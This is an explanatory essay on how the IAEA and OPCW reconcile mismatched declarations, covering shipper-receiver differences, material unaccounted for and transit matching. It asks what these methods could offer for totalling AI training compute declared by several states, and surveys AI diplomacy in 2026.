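# Reconciling mismatched arms control declarations, and what it offers for totalling AI training compute across states

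## The problem of adding up what several states declare

A company can train one AI model on chips in several countries at once. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The chips pass text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, compare the network's output with the output the developers want, and adjust the parameters slightly to narrow the gap. They repeat this for weeks or months. Most of the chips in a run are usually close together because they have to exchange results constantly, but developers can also divide the work between distant sites, including sites in different countries, if they accept somewhat slower training and a lot of extra engineering.

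In a hypothetical example, a treaty limits any single training run to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations in country A, 4 × 10²⁵ in country B and 3 × 10²⁵ in country C. Each government checks the data centres on its own soil and truthfully reports a figure below the limit, but the whole run used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a fifth more than the treaty allows.

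To learn that total, a verification body, the international organisation that receives and checks states' reports, needs the actual figure from every contributing state. Three statements that a share lies "below the limit" are compatible with any total up to 3 × 10²⁶. The body also needs to know that the figures belong to the same run, because three separate runs of these sizes would break no rule. If even the smallest contributor, country C, sends nothing, the other two figures add up to 9 × 10²⁵ and the run looks legal.

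### Why the unit is FLOP

The operations in this example are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of the kind of number that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it gives the size of a run only when multiplied by the run's duration.

For most current language models a simple rule gives the approximate count. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the network processes one token (a word or a piece of a word), and in about four more when the training software works out how to correct the network. Training compute C is therefore roughly

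C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the run in the illustration. (Some models switch on only part of the network for each token; N then counts only the active part.)

FLOP would be a better unit for these totals than chip-hours or money. A chip from 2026 does far more work in an hour than one from 2020, and the price of a run changes with discounts and electricity tariffs. A verification body can add FLOP from different countries without asking which chips did the work, though the total is only roughly comparable because chips can trade numerical precision for speed. FLOP is also only a rough guide to what the finished model can do, because better training methods get more out of the same amount of compute. But developers can estimate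 FLOP before there is a model to test, and some domestic laws already use FLOP thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties.

### Declarations and the bodies that check them

A declaration is a formal report in which a state tells an international body about quantities or activities that a treaty covers. A plant or laboratory normally reports to its own government rather than to the international body. A national office compiles the reports, and the state is responsible for the result. Two organisations have worked with such declarations for decades.

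The older one is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose Statute entered into force in 1957. Its central task in arms control comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), Article III of the treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Safeguards are the accounts, measurements and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons. The duty covers activities within the state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere.

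That last phrase would matter for compute. A data centre may be in one country, belong to a company from a second and serve a customer in a third, and an agreement that covered only activity on a state's own territory would leave the other two governments with nothing to report. Article III of the nuclear treaty places its duty only on states without nuclear weapons, and exempts the five that the treaty recognises as having them. An agreement on training compute would instead have to bind the leading states first, since the largest runs take place in the United States and China.

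The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the corresponding job for the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The job is difficult because many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used in ordinary goods. The Convention therefore sorts the chemicals it names into three lists, called schedules. Verification is stricter for chemicals that pose a greater risk, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*.

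Schedule 1 holds chemicals, such as ricin, that work as weapons or easily could and have few or no peaceful uses. A state may make no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals a year and possess no more than one tonne at any time. Schedule 2 holds precursors, and some agents, that also have a moderate commercial use. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is a precursor of mustard gas and an ingredient of water-based inks. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry uses on a large scale. Phosgene, once a weapon, is now a raw material for polycarbonate resins, and triethanolamine, a precursor of nitrogen mustard gas, is used in shampoo. A plant site that makes unlisted organic chemicals must also be declared if, in a year, it makes more than 200 tonnes of them in total or one of its plants makes more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

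AI chips are more like triethanolamine than ricin, because most of their uses are legal and commercial, so their presence in a country proves nothing. The Convention's closest equivalent to a limit on training compute is the one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals, but that ceiling applies to each state separately, so the OPCW never has to add one state's tonnage to another's.

Both organisations compare many declarations. When nuclear material or a scheduled chemical crosses a border, the sending and receiving states may each report it, and their reports often disagree. In these cases both states are reporting the same quantity, whereas the states' shares of a training run have to be added together.

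### Why honest figures differ

Two declarations can disagree even if nobody is cheating. Suppose a farmer weighs a load of potatoes at 1,000 kilograms on 30 December and sends it to a shop, which weighs it at 980 kilograms on 2 January. Fifteen of the missing kilograms are sacks, which the farmer's definition of the load includes and the shop's does not. The other five come from differences between the scales and from moisture that the potatoes lost on the way.

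The gap becomes much larger in their annual totals, because the farmer counts the load in the old year and the shop counts it in the new one. Suppose instead that both follow the same rule and record no load under a tonne. The farmer records his 1,000 kilograms but the shop leaves out its 980, so anyone who compares their books finds a delivery that nobody seems to have received.

States may count and report training compute differently. One government might take the FLOP count from the developer's logs, while another estimates it from the number of chips and the hours they ran. They might disagree on whether to include an attempt that the developer abandoned and restarted. A run that begins in October and ends in February falls into two reporting years, and a state may send its figures late or not at all. Because some of these discrepancies will be innocent and others may conceal violations,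 a verification body needs rules for how large a gap to tolerate, whom to ask about the rest, and when to send inspectors.

### International agreements in late 2026

No verification body is responsible for totalling training compute across states. As of early December 2026, no publicly reported international agreement limits training compute or requires states to declare it. Governments have discussed advanced AI a good deal during the year, but mostly other aspects of it.

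The United States and China agreed at a summit in late September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Their statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are a small example of mismatched records. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "in November 2026". Neither quoted passage mentions compute. Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* lists the dialogue's subjects as safety, risk management, model testing and human oversight.

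In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says even the incident channel would require two steps. Both governments would first need domestic systems that make companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Compute declarations would need the same two steps in the same order. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

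After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Without a written commitment or a way to monitor it, a verification body has nothing to compare.

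Compute enters the US-China relationship through export controls. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US government is therefore already concerned about computing that a user in one country does on chips in another. It addresses this through its own licensing rules, which don't require other states to declare anything.

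The United Nations does not yet have a framework for AI risks. At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework within a year, with independent oversight. The summit sought common principles and methods that states could fit into their own systems, rather than a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Participants also wanted to spread computing power more widely. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes a proposal for shared regional pools of processors, so that every country has a basic supply. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls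 for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such methods could one day include an accounting of compute, though he did not propose this in his reported remarks, and he leaves office at the end of December.

The Paris Call, which governments and AI companies signed in November, is more specific. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists its undertakings: a common framework for evaluating models, early warning of serious incidents, mechanisms for shutting systems down, and a public repository of non-sensitive test results in standard formats. The repository is the closest to a shared system of records, but it would hold findings about finished models, and the list includes no limit on training compute and no duty to declare it. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders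 had signed by the time of the Bridgetown summit. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Call lacks teeth, which is hard to dispute given the undertakings. Still, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), from the same week, contains the premise of the three-country example, that frontier models, the most advanced ones, "transcend national borders in their development".

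A voluntary accord between the White House and six American technology companies sets firmer dates. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 and hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the end of January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. These commitments cover the companies' internal controls, and no state reports anything to another under them.

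The politics do not favour a treaty soon. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects" any effort to establish worldwide control of AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called that month for the AI industry to pace its development of frontier models, but even he concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may be out of reach (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026). Martin and Kelly are more hopeful about the technical side, arguing that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit (*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, 2026).

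If several states each declared their share of the compute used in one training run, which parts of the nuclear and chemical arms control systems could a verification body reuse to reach a total it can trust, and which parts work only because uranium and chemicals can be weighed? Researchers can study this now, without predicting whether states will ever sign a limit on training compute, because both systems have long records of handling figures that do not agree.

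## How nuclear accounting judges a difference between sender and receiver

When one plant sends uranium to another, the sender states how much the shipment contains and the receiver measures what arrives. The two figures rarely agree to the gram. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) defines the shipper-receiver difference as the gap between the quantity of nuclear material in a batch as the shipping area states it and as the receiving area measures it. The document is the template for the agreements under which states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards.

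A batch is a portion of material that a plant treats as one unit in its accounts and describes with a single set of measurements or specifications. The "area" is a material balance area, usually a whole plant but sometimes part of one, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of everything inside. Under the definition, the receiver has to measure the batch, while the sender can calculate its figure. For example, a reactor operator can work out how much plutonium is in used fuel from the power the reactor has generated.

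### One batch in two sets of books

Suppose an enrichment plant in country A sends a fuel factory in country B a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the compound in which enrichment plants process uranium. The sender weighs the cylinder and subtracts its empty weight. A laboratory analyses a sample to find what fraction of the contents is uranium, and what fraction of that uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The sender reports 1,500 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, or 60 kilograms of uranium-235. The factory weighs and samples the cylinder again and finds 1,497 kilograms of uranium.

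According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), the factory must first report the receipt at the sender's figure of 1,500 kilograms, so that the IAEA can match country B's report of the arrival to country A's report of the shipment. The factory then reports a shipper-receiver difference of 3 kilograms, which brings the IAEA's account into line with the 1,497 kilograms in the factory's own books. It dates this entry to the day it determined the new weight, not the day the cylinder arrived.

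In the IAEA's template, the 3-kilogram entry is an adjustment, not a correction. A plant makes a correction when it finds a mistake or gets a better measurement of something it has already reported, and it must identify the entry it is correcting. An adjustment leaves the original figure unchanged, so Country B's account shows a receipt of 1,500 kilograms and a separate reduction of 3. Anyone who examines the account years later can see that two plants measured the same cylinder and got different results.

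National authorities have to review such differences before the IAEA becomes involved. The template requires every state to have an accounting system that estimates the precision and accuracy of its measurements and includes procedures for identifying, reviewing and evaluating shipper-receiver differences. It gives no figure for how large a difference may be. The IAEA's handbook leaves that to the state authority, which should decide where plants may declare differences, derive limits from the quality of the measurements, and specify what a plant must do when a difference exceeds them. The cause of any significant difference should be investigated, and in extreme cases the state must send the IAEA a special report. The handbook also recommends telling other interested parties, partly for financial reasons. In the illustration, the factory may have paid for 3 kilograms of enriched uranium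 that it cannot find, so it has a reason to complain even if no inspector looks at the accounts.

### The standard error of a difference

Whether 3 kilograms is a lot depends on how well the two plants measure. The standard error of a measurement is the typical size of its error. Suppose it is 1.5 kilograms for each plant, or a tenth of one per cent of the batch. The typical gap between their results is less than 3 kilograms, because the plants make their errors independently and will often both be high or both be low. The rule for combining independent errors is to square them, add the squares and take the square root:

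standard error of the difference = √(sender's standard error² + receiver's standard error²)

The standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 kilograms, so the observed difference of 3 kilograms is 1.4 standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, two honest plants will differ by at least that much about one time in six, so the cylinder passes.

Evaluators usually treat a difference as significant once it exceeds two or three standard errors. Even when both plants are honest, the difference will exceed two standard errors in about one batch in 22, and three in about one in 370. A factory that receives 1,000 batches a year would therefore investigate about 45 false alarms a year under the lower limit and about three under the higher one.

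Raising the limit reduces false alarms but lets larger losses go unnoticed. With a limit of two standard errors, which is 4.2 kilograms here, a thief who takes 4.2 kilograms from the cylinder has an even chance of escaping detection, because measurement errors are as likely to shrink the apparent gap as to widen it. A loss has to be about 7.7 kilograms to have a 95 per cent chance of crossing that limit. With a limit of three standard errors, it has to be almost 10 kilograms.

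### Random and systematic error

These calculations work for one cylinder, but a factory receives many, and small differences can add up. Suppose ten cylinders arrive from the same sender and each is 3 kilograms short, for a total shortfall of 30 kilograms. To judge that total, an evaluator needs to know how the errors in one measurement relate to the errors in the next.

Random error changes unpredictably from one measurement to another, as when a draught disturbs the scale or a laboratory happens to take a slightly richer sample. These errors tend to cancel over many batches. Systematic error repeats from one measurement to the next. A scale that reads slightly heavy does so for every cylinder until somebody recalibrates it, so the total error grows with each delivery.

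The standard error of the ten-batch total is √10 times that of one batch if all the errors are random and independent, and ten times if they are all systematic. Real measurements have both kinds of error. The last row of the table assumes that both plants have equal random and systematic errors, with the same total error per batch as before.

| Illustration | Total difference (kg) | Standard error (kg) | Difference in standard errors |
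|---|---|---|---|
| One batch | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Ten batches, errors independent | 30 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Ten batches, errors wholly systematic | 30 | 21.2 | 1.4 |
| Ten batches, equal random and systematic errors | 30 | 15.7 | 1.9 |

The same 30 kilograms can thus be an alarming loss, which chance would produce roughly once in 100,000 trials, or an ordinary disagreement between two scales. It is impossible to tell which from the total alone, and more deliveries do not help. In the equal case, if every further cylinder is also 3 kilograms short, the ratio rises towards 2.0 but never reaches it, because adding cylinders averages out only the random part of the error.

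The pattern of the individual differences can hint at their cause. If errors were purely random, ten differences in a row would all have the same sign only about once in 500 times. Ten successive shortfalls therefore suggest a persistent cause, such as a biased instrument or someone removing the same small amount from each cylinder. A factory with several suppliers can narrow this down by keeping a running total of the differences for each one. If every supplier's cylinders arrive light, the factory's own scale is the likely cause, but if only one supplier's do, the factory should check that supplier or the route.

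A check against something that neither plant controls is better still. The IAEA's template allows inspectors to obtain duplicates of a plant's samples, to have the IAEA's own standard samples analysed, and to arrange for the plant to calibrate its instruments against appropriate absolute standards. If the factory's scale gives the right weight for a reference mass, the factory can no longer attribute the difference to its scale.

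### The International Target Values

Evaluators need believable figures for the errors to use the test. An operator who could choose his own standard error could make any difference look insignificant by claiming poor equipment. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) gives evaluators a common reference by listing the random and systematic errors that a typical plant laboratory or safeguards inspector should be able to achieve in normal working conditions. These values are goals, not legal requirements, and a good laboratory can do better under ideal conditions.

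The values start from a database, built by the IAEA over more than 30 years, that pairs operators' declared figures with inspectors' measurements of the same material. IAEA analysts use these pairs to estimate random and systematic errors, and outside specialists from laboratories, plants and national authorities review the results. Because the estimates come from observed differences, they can include sources of error that nobody has identified. When there are too few pairs, the specialists propose provisional values from technical knowledge. Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues (2024), in *International Target Values*, report that the IAEA now updates the values as needed, rather than every ten years.

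A few of them show how much the quality of measurement varies. All are percentages of the quantity measured, expressed as one standard error.

| Measurement | Random | Systematic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing on a platform with load cells, up to 15 tonnes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Uranium content of a pure compound, by gravimetry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Uranium-235 content of low-enriched hexafluoride, by gas-source mass spectrometry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
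| Enrichment of low-enriched hexafluoride, by a gamma-ray detector outside a steel container | 5 | 2 | 5.4 |
| Plutonium in dilute waste solutions, by alpha spectrometry | 7 | 7 | 10 |

Gravimetry measures the uranium in a sample by converting it to an oxide of known composition and weighing the oxide. A plant that combines load-cell weighing with gravimetry has a total error of √(0.07² + 0.07²), about 0.1 per cent, which for 1,500 kilograms is the 1.5 kilograms in the illustration. Half of the variance (the square of the standard error) is random and half systematic, so the most realistic of the ten-batch cases is the one with equal random and systematic errors. This total excludes sampling error, which adds a random error of only 0.05 per cent for low-enriched hexafluoride but 0.2 per cent for uranium oxide powder, more than the weighing and laboratory errors combined. For dirty scrap the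 sampling error reaches 10 per cent, so a shortfall that would be alarming in pure product could be due to sampling error alone.

A gamma-ray detector outside the steel can confirm on the spot that a cylinder holds low-enriched uranium, as declared, but its error of several per cent is too large to check a difference of 0.2 per cent. To settle a dispute that small, the inspector has to take a sample and send it to a laboratory.

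Some specialists have questioned the separate columns for random and systematic error, because measurement laboratories normally follow an international guide that attaches a single total uncertainty to each result. Preparing the 2010 edition involved what the IAEA calls "a passionate discussion" about whether the target values were consistent with that guide. The evaluators replied that they need both components whenever they add measurements together, and the group agreed to keep both and print the total in an extra column. The evaluators had the better case, because someone given only the combined figure of 0.1 per cent for each plant could not tell whether ten short cylinders differ by 1.4 standard errors or by 4.5.

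### Why the test also needs a quantity

Statistical significance measures how surprising a difference is, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. If two plants weigh the same 20-kilogram can of low-enriched uranium powder on electronic balances with an error of 0.03 per cent, their results should agree to within a few grams. A gap of 30 grams would be 3.5 standard errors, which is highly significant, but at 4 per cent enrichment it would involve only about one gram of uranium-235. A plant that had to investigate every such gap would spend much of its time on amounts too small to be useful for a bomb.

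US regulations therefore require plants with low-enriched uranium to resolve a shipper-receiver difference only if it exceeds both twice the combined standard error for the shipment and 500 grams of uranium-235 (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 74.31). The single cylinder in the illustration is below both limits, and its missing 3 kilograms of uranium contain only 120 grams of uranium-235. If the ten cylinders arrive as one shipment, the shortfall contains 1.2 kilograms of uranium-235 and exceeds the limit in grams. The operator then has to investigate if the errors are independent, but not if they are half systematic, because the shortfall is then only 1.9 standard errors.

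Requiring a difference to exceed both limits removes trivial cases, but it does not catch a large difference that stays within the measurement error, which in a big plant can be a serious amount of material. The IAEA measures such amounts against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further before using it in a weapon.

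Operators use the 500-gram limit in the US rule to decide when a difference is too small to pursue. The significant quantity is the amount whose diversion the IAEA must be able to detect, since its template makes timely detection of such diversions the objective of safeguards. A single cylinder in the illustration holds 60 kilograms of uranium-235, so stealing all of it would still fall short of one significant quantity.

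Suppose that the factory receives 625 of these cylinders in a year, or about 940 tonnes of uranium, and that neither plant recalibrates its instruments. At the target values, random errors become negligible in the yearly total, but systematic errors give it a standard error of about 940 kilograms of uranium. Twice that amount, at 4 per cent enrichment, contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity. The factory could lose that much over the year and the total difference would only just reach the limit for significance.

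A stricter limit would not help much, because it would mostly produce more false alarms. Recalibrating several times a year would help, provided each calibration starts afresh, because an error that changes between calibrations partly cancels over the year. The IAEA's template treats accounting as the fundamental measure but adds containment and surveillance, such as seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. An intact seal on a cylinder is evidence that nobody removed anything on the way, even if the two scales disagree.

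### Material unaccounted for

A shipper-receiver difference compares two plants' figures for the same batch. Material unaccounted for, usually shortened to MUF, compares one plant's books with its own stock. The plant starts from its last stocktaking, adds everything that has come in and subtracts everything that has gone out or otherwise left the account. The result is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. It then takes stock again:

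MUF = book inventory − physical inventory

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is positive when a plant's operator finds less material than expected and negative when the operator finds more. At a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, it is almost never zero, because every measurement has an error and some material stays behind in pipes and filters. In the IAEA's handbook, MUF is an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion, not evidence of diversion in itself. Evaluators judge it against the combined error of all the measurements used to calculate it, much as they judge a shipper-receiver difference against the errors in the shipper's and receiver's measurements.

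The figure depends on how the factory recorded its receipts. Suppose it started the year with 20,000 kilograms of uranium, received the ten cylinders, shipped nothing, and found 34,970 kilograms at its next stocktaking. The table lists these entries in the order states report them to the IAEA, and treats the factory's own measurements as correct to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Entry (kg of uranium, illustration) | Factory measures the receipts | Factory accepts the sender's figures |
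|---|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Receipts, at the sender's figures | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Ending book inventory | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Shipper-receiver difference | −30 | 0 |
| Adjusted book inventory | 34,970 | 35,000 |
| Ending physical inventory | 34,970 | 34,970 |
| MUF | 0 | 30 |

The factory holds the same uranium in both columns. If it accepts the sender's figures, the sender's measurement error looks like a loss at the factory, and investigators start looking in the wrong country. If the sender had actually taken 30 kilograms before dispatch, its own books would still balance and the shortage would show up in the factory's.

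Measuring the receipts gives a dishonest factory a different way to cheat. It could take 30 kilograms out of the cylinders, report that they had arrived short, and end the year with a MUF of zero. The IAEA can therefore be reassured by a MUF of zero only if it can trust the receipt measurements. Its template lets inspectors check them by measuring and sealing the material before it leaves the sender's country, and by measuring it again when the receiver unpacks it. Inspectors may also use routine inspections to look into possible causes of shipper-receiver differences and MUF.

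The IAEA's handbook suggests dividing a fuel factory into three material balance areas: one for the store of incoming material, one for the production process and one for the store of finished products. Shipper-receiver differences then arise in the first store and are kept separate from the production process's MUF. The MUF calculation for the process also leaves out the large stocks in the two stores, so a small loss on the production line is easier to see.

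Nuclear power plants mostly accept the sender's figure because fuel arrives in sealed assemblies that operators are reluctant to cut open. The operator identifies and counts the assemblies, and if they are all there, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. This is good evidence that no assembly is missing, but it doesn't test whether the fuel factory stated the right amount of uranium, so an error in that figure can stay in the accounts for years.

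A difference between the sender's and receiver's figures may come to light if the used fuel goes to a reprocessing plant, which dissolves it and measures the contents. By then, part of the uranium has turned into plutonium and other elements, and the sender has calculated the amount of plutonium from the reactor's operating record. If the calculation overstates the plutonium by 1 per cent, every shipment appears about 1 per cent short. A shortfall of that size in one shipment may not be conclusive, because the target values for a single measurement of dissolved fuel include sampling errors of 0.3 per cent random and 0.2 per cent systematic, before any laboratory error. But after shipments with a stated total of 800 kilograms, the accumulated difference is 8 kilograms, one significant quantity, even if nobody has removed any plutonium.

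## How the IAEA pairs shipment and receipt reports

Before the IAEA can test whether the difference between the sender's 1,500 kilograms and the receiver's 1,497 is significant, it has to establish that both weights are for the same cylinder. Country A's report of the shipment and country B's report of the receipt arrive separately, sometimes months apart, among thousands of entries for similar cylinders. The agency calls working out which receipt belongs to which shipment "transit matching".

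An export without a matching receipt could mean that someone diverted the cylinder on the way, that country B received it and kept it out of its accounts, or that a clerk mistyped a batch name.

### Before the cylinder leaves

For large exports, the IAEA's first record is a notice in advance. According to a guide to safeguards reporting by the IAEA (2016), a state must notify the agency at least two weeks before a plant packs a shipment of more than one effective kilogram. This unit gives more weight to material that is closer to use in a weapon. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the mass in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

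1,500 × 0.04² = 2.4 effective kilograms

The cylinder in the illustration therefore needs advance notice. At 90 per cent enrichment, any shipment of more than about 1.2 kilograms of uranium would need it. A state cannot avoid the rule by splitting up an export, because smaller shipments to the same country within three months count as one.

The notice gives inspectors time to check the quantity, take samples or seal the containers, but it does not change any account. Once notified, the IAEA also expects to see the shipment in country A's accounts, and it will probably write to ask why if the entry never comes. Under the IAEA's 1972 template, an importing state must also give notice of a shipment this large, no later than the day it becomes responsible for the material.

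Nardi, who headed the IAEA's data processing services section, explained in 1986 that material is in transit from the time it leaves the first plant's material balance area until it reaches the second's. Under the template, one state is responsible for the cylinder at every moment of the trip. The exporter is responsible until the importer takes over, at a point the two states choose but no later than the cylinder's arrival. A third country does not become responsible merely because the cylinder crosses its territory or travels on a ship under its flag. If the cylinder disappears at sea, the agreed handover point determines which state has to explain the loss.

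### Two entries for one cylinder

The accounts are updated through inventory change reports, in which a state lists the increases and decreases of nuclear material in one material balance area, batch by batch. Each report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. *Nuclear Safeguards Reporting System Requirements Specification* (Cain, Kovacic and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a change on 17 June, which the state must report by 30 July.

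Code 10, a part of each state's arrangements with the agency, sets the format of these reports. The table shows how the cylinder would be reported under the model version of Code 10, the IAEA's *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (2017). The dates and batch names are invented.

| Field (illustration) | Country A's shipment | Country B's receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Type of change | SF (shipment foreign) | RF (receipt foreign) |
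| Date of change | 17 June | 9 July |
| Other party | The fuel factory in B | The enrichment plant in A |
| Batch name | EP-4471 | FF-0093 |
| Shipper's batch name | (not used) | EP-4471 |
| Items in the batch | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of uranium | 1,500,000 g | 1,500,000 g |
| Weight of uranium-235 | 60,000 g | 60,000 g |
| Basis of the weight | M (measured here) | N (measured elsewhere) |

Another code in each entry describes the material's physical and chemical form, its container, its purity and whether it has been in a reactor.

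The weights agree exactly because the factory reports the sender's figure as the weight it received. A match therefore confirms that both states are accounting for the same cylinder, but it is not evidence of how much uranium the cylinder contains.

Code 10 lets states file reports with some information missing. A receiver who does not know the sender's batch name writes UNKNOWN, and a state that does not know the code of the foreign plant may give only the country. This helps states report on time, but each missing detail makes the entries harder to pair.

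Some states use an older fixed format, which dates from the 80-column cards of the early 1970s. It has one eight-character field for the batch name, as Cain and colleagues show. The newer format allows sixteen characters and has a separate field for the sender's name for the batch. A receiver using the older format cannot copy a twelve-character name from the sender in full.

A shipment can remain unmatched for a while even when both states report fully and on time. If a cylinder leaves country A on 30 June and reaches country B on 2 August, A must report the shipment by 30 July, but B has until 30 September to report the receipt. The IAEA may therefore have the shipment report for two months before it gets the receipt report.

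### What software can pair

The IAEA has been trying to automate this work for decades. Analysts once matched international transfers by reading through long lists of declarations and using their judgement. Costantini (1990), in *The Application of Expert System Techniques to International Transit Matching*, describes a program that had completely replaced the manual system for international transfers since January 1989. People still made the decisions, but the program reduced the work of finding likely pairs among many other transactions. Costantini attributed the difficulty of matching to differences in how countries reported.

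The same difficulty remained a quarter of a century later. In *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Gilligan, Snow and colleagues (2016) found that the IAEA was receiving reports of about 900,000 nuclear material transactions a year. About 500,000 of these were transfers within or between states. Software could match about 95 per cent of the domestic transfers, but only 25 per cent of the foreign ones.

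Gilligan and colleagues do not say how many of the transfers were foreign, so the analysts' workload is uncertain. If every transfer had been domestic, the software would have left 25,000 unmatched. If one in ten had crossed a border, it would have left 60,000, 37,500 of them foreign. These figures are now ten years old. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) repeats the two percentages from a 2017 study by the same laboratory, so it does not show whether matching had improved or worsened in the meantime.

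The rules help explain why reports of domestic transfers pair up so much better than those of foreign transfers. Code 10 requires both plants in a domestic transfer to use the same description code for the material, and each must name the other's material balance area. One national authority also receives both reports and can resolve a disagreement before reporting to the IAEA. In a foreign transfer, each national authority normally has only its own side's report, and the IAEA is the first to see both.

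### Why foreign transfers fail to match

According to the IAEA's guide, automatic matching works best when the receiver reports the same batch name and amounts as the sender. Receivers often have practical reasons to report these differently. For example, a factory may give every incoming batch a name from its own stock system, or combine two deliveries and report them as one.

Suppose the factory receives 600 kilograms from one supplier and 900 from another, combines them and reports a receipt of 1,500 under a new name. An analyst then has to find the two shipments that make up the total. If 20 shipments to the factory are unmatched, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. The quantities may not identify the right combination, because full cylinders of the same type hold similar amounts and several combinations may fit. Cain and colleagues also mention cases where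 one shipment becomes several receipts, and where several shipments correspond to several receipts.

Other mismatches come from events after the sender has reported. In February 2016, Oak Ridge held a meeting with officials from the United States, Canada, Japan, the IAEA and Euratom (the European Union's nuclear inspectorate). They discussed the case of a cargo ship that breaks down and returns without delivering its cargo. Unless the exporting state corrects its accounts, the IAEA will wait for a receipt report that never comes. In another case discussed at the meeting, an exporter had given the code of a foreign plant that no longer operated.

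The two states may also disagree about whether the material belongs in these reports. Full safeguards accounting begins only when uranium reaches a certain purity and form, which concentrated uranium ore normally has not. A receiving state sometimes reports such ore as natural uranium under full safeguards, while the sender correctly leaves it out of its inventory change report, so the IAEA has a record of the receipt but no matching record of the shipment.

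Gilligan and colleagues conclude that inaccurate reports hinder matching more than late ones do, though they do not say how much each cause contributes. This is encouraging, since agreeing on names and codes is easier than speeding up shipments.

The IAEA sends states periodic lists of shipments that no receiver has declared and receipts that no sender has declared. It leaves out transactions at or below minimum amounts set out in a 1985 letter. The minimums are 16 grams of plutonium, 50 grams of fissile content in highly enriched uranium, and 150 grams of fissile content in low-enriched uranium. Each is one five-hundredth of a significant quantity, so 500 unmatched transfers of that size could in principle add up to a significant quantity without appearing in any list. Both states must still include these transfers in their inventory change reports.

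Much of the advice from the Oak Ridge meeting is administrative. Each state should train the people who write its reports. It should also have one email address for questions about matching reports, so that the IAEA can still reach someone when an official changes jobs. States should get to know their counterparts in their main trading partners and, if possible, agree to confirm receipts directly. Gilligan and colleagues said that leaving matches unresolved for years or even decades was unacceptable, which suggests that some had been open for a long time.

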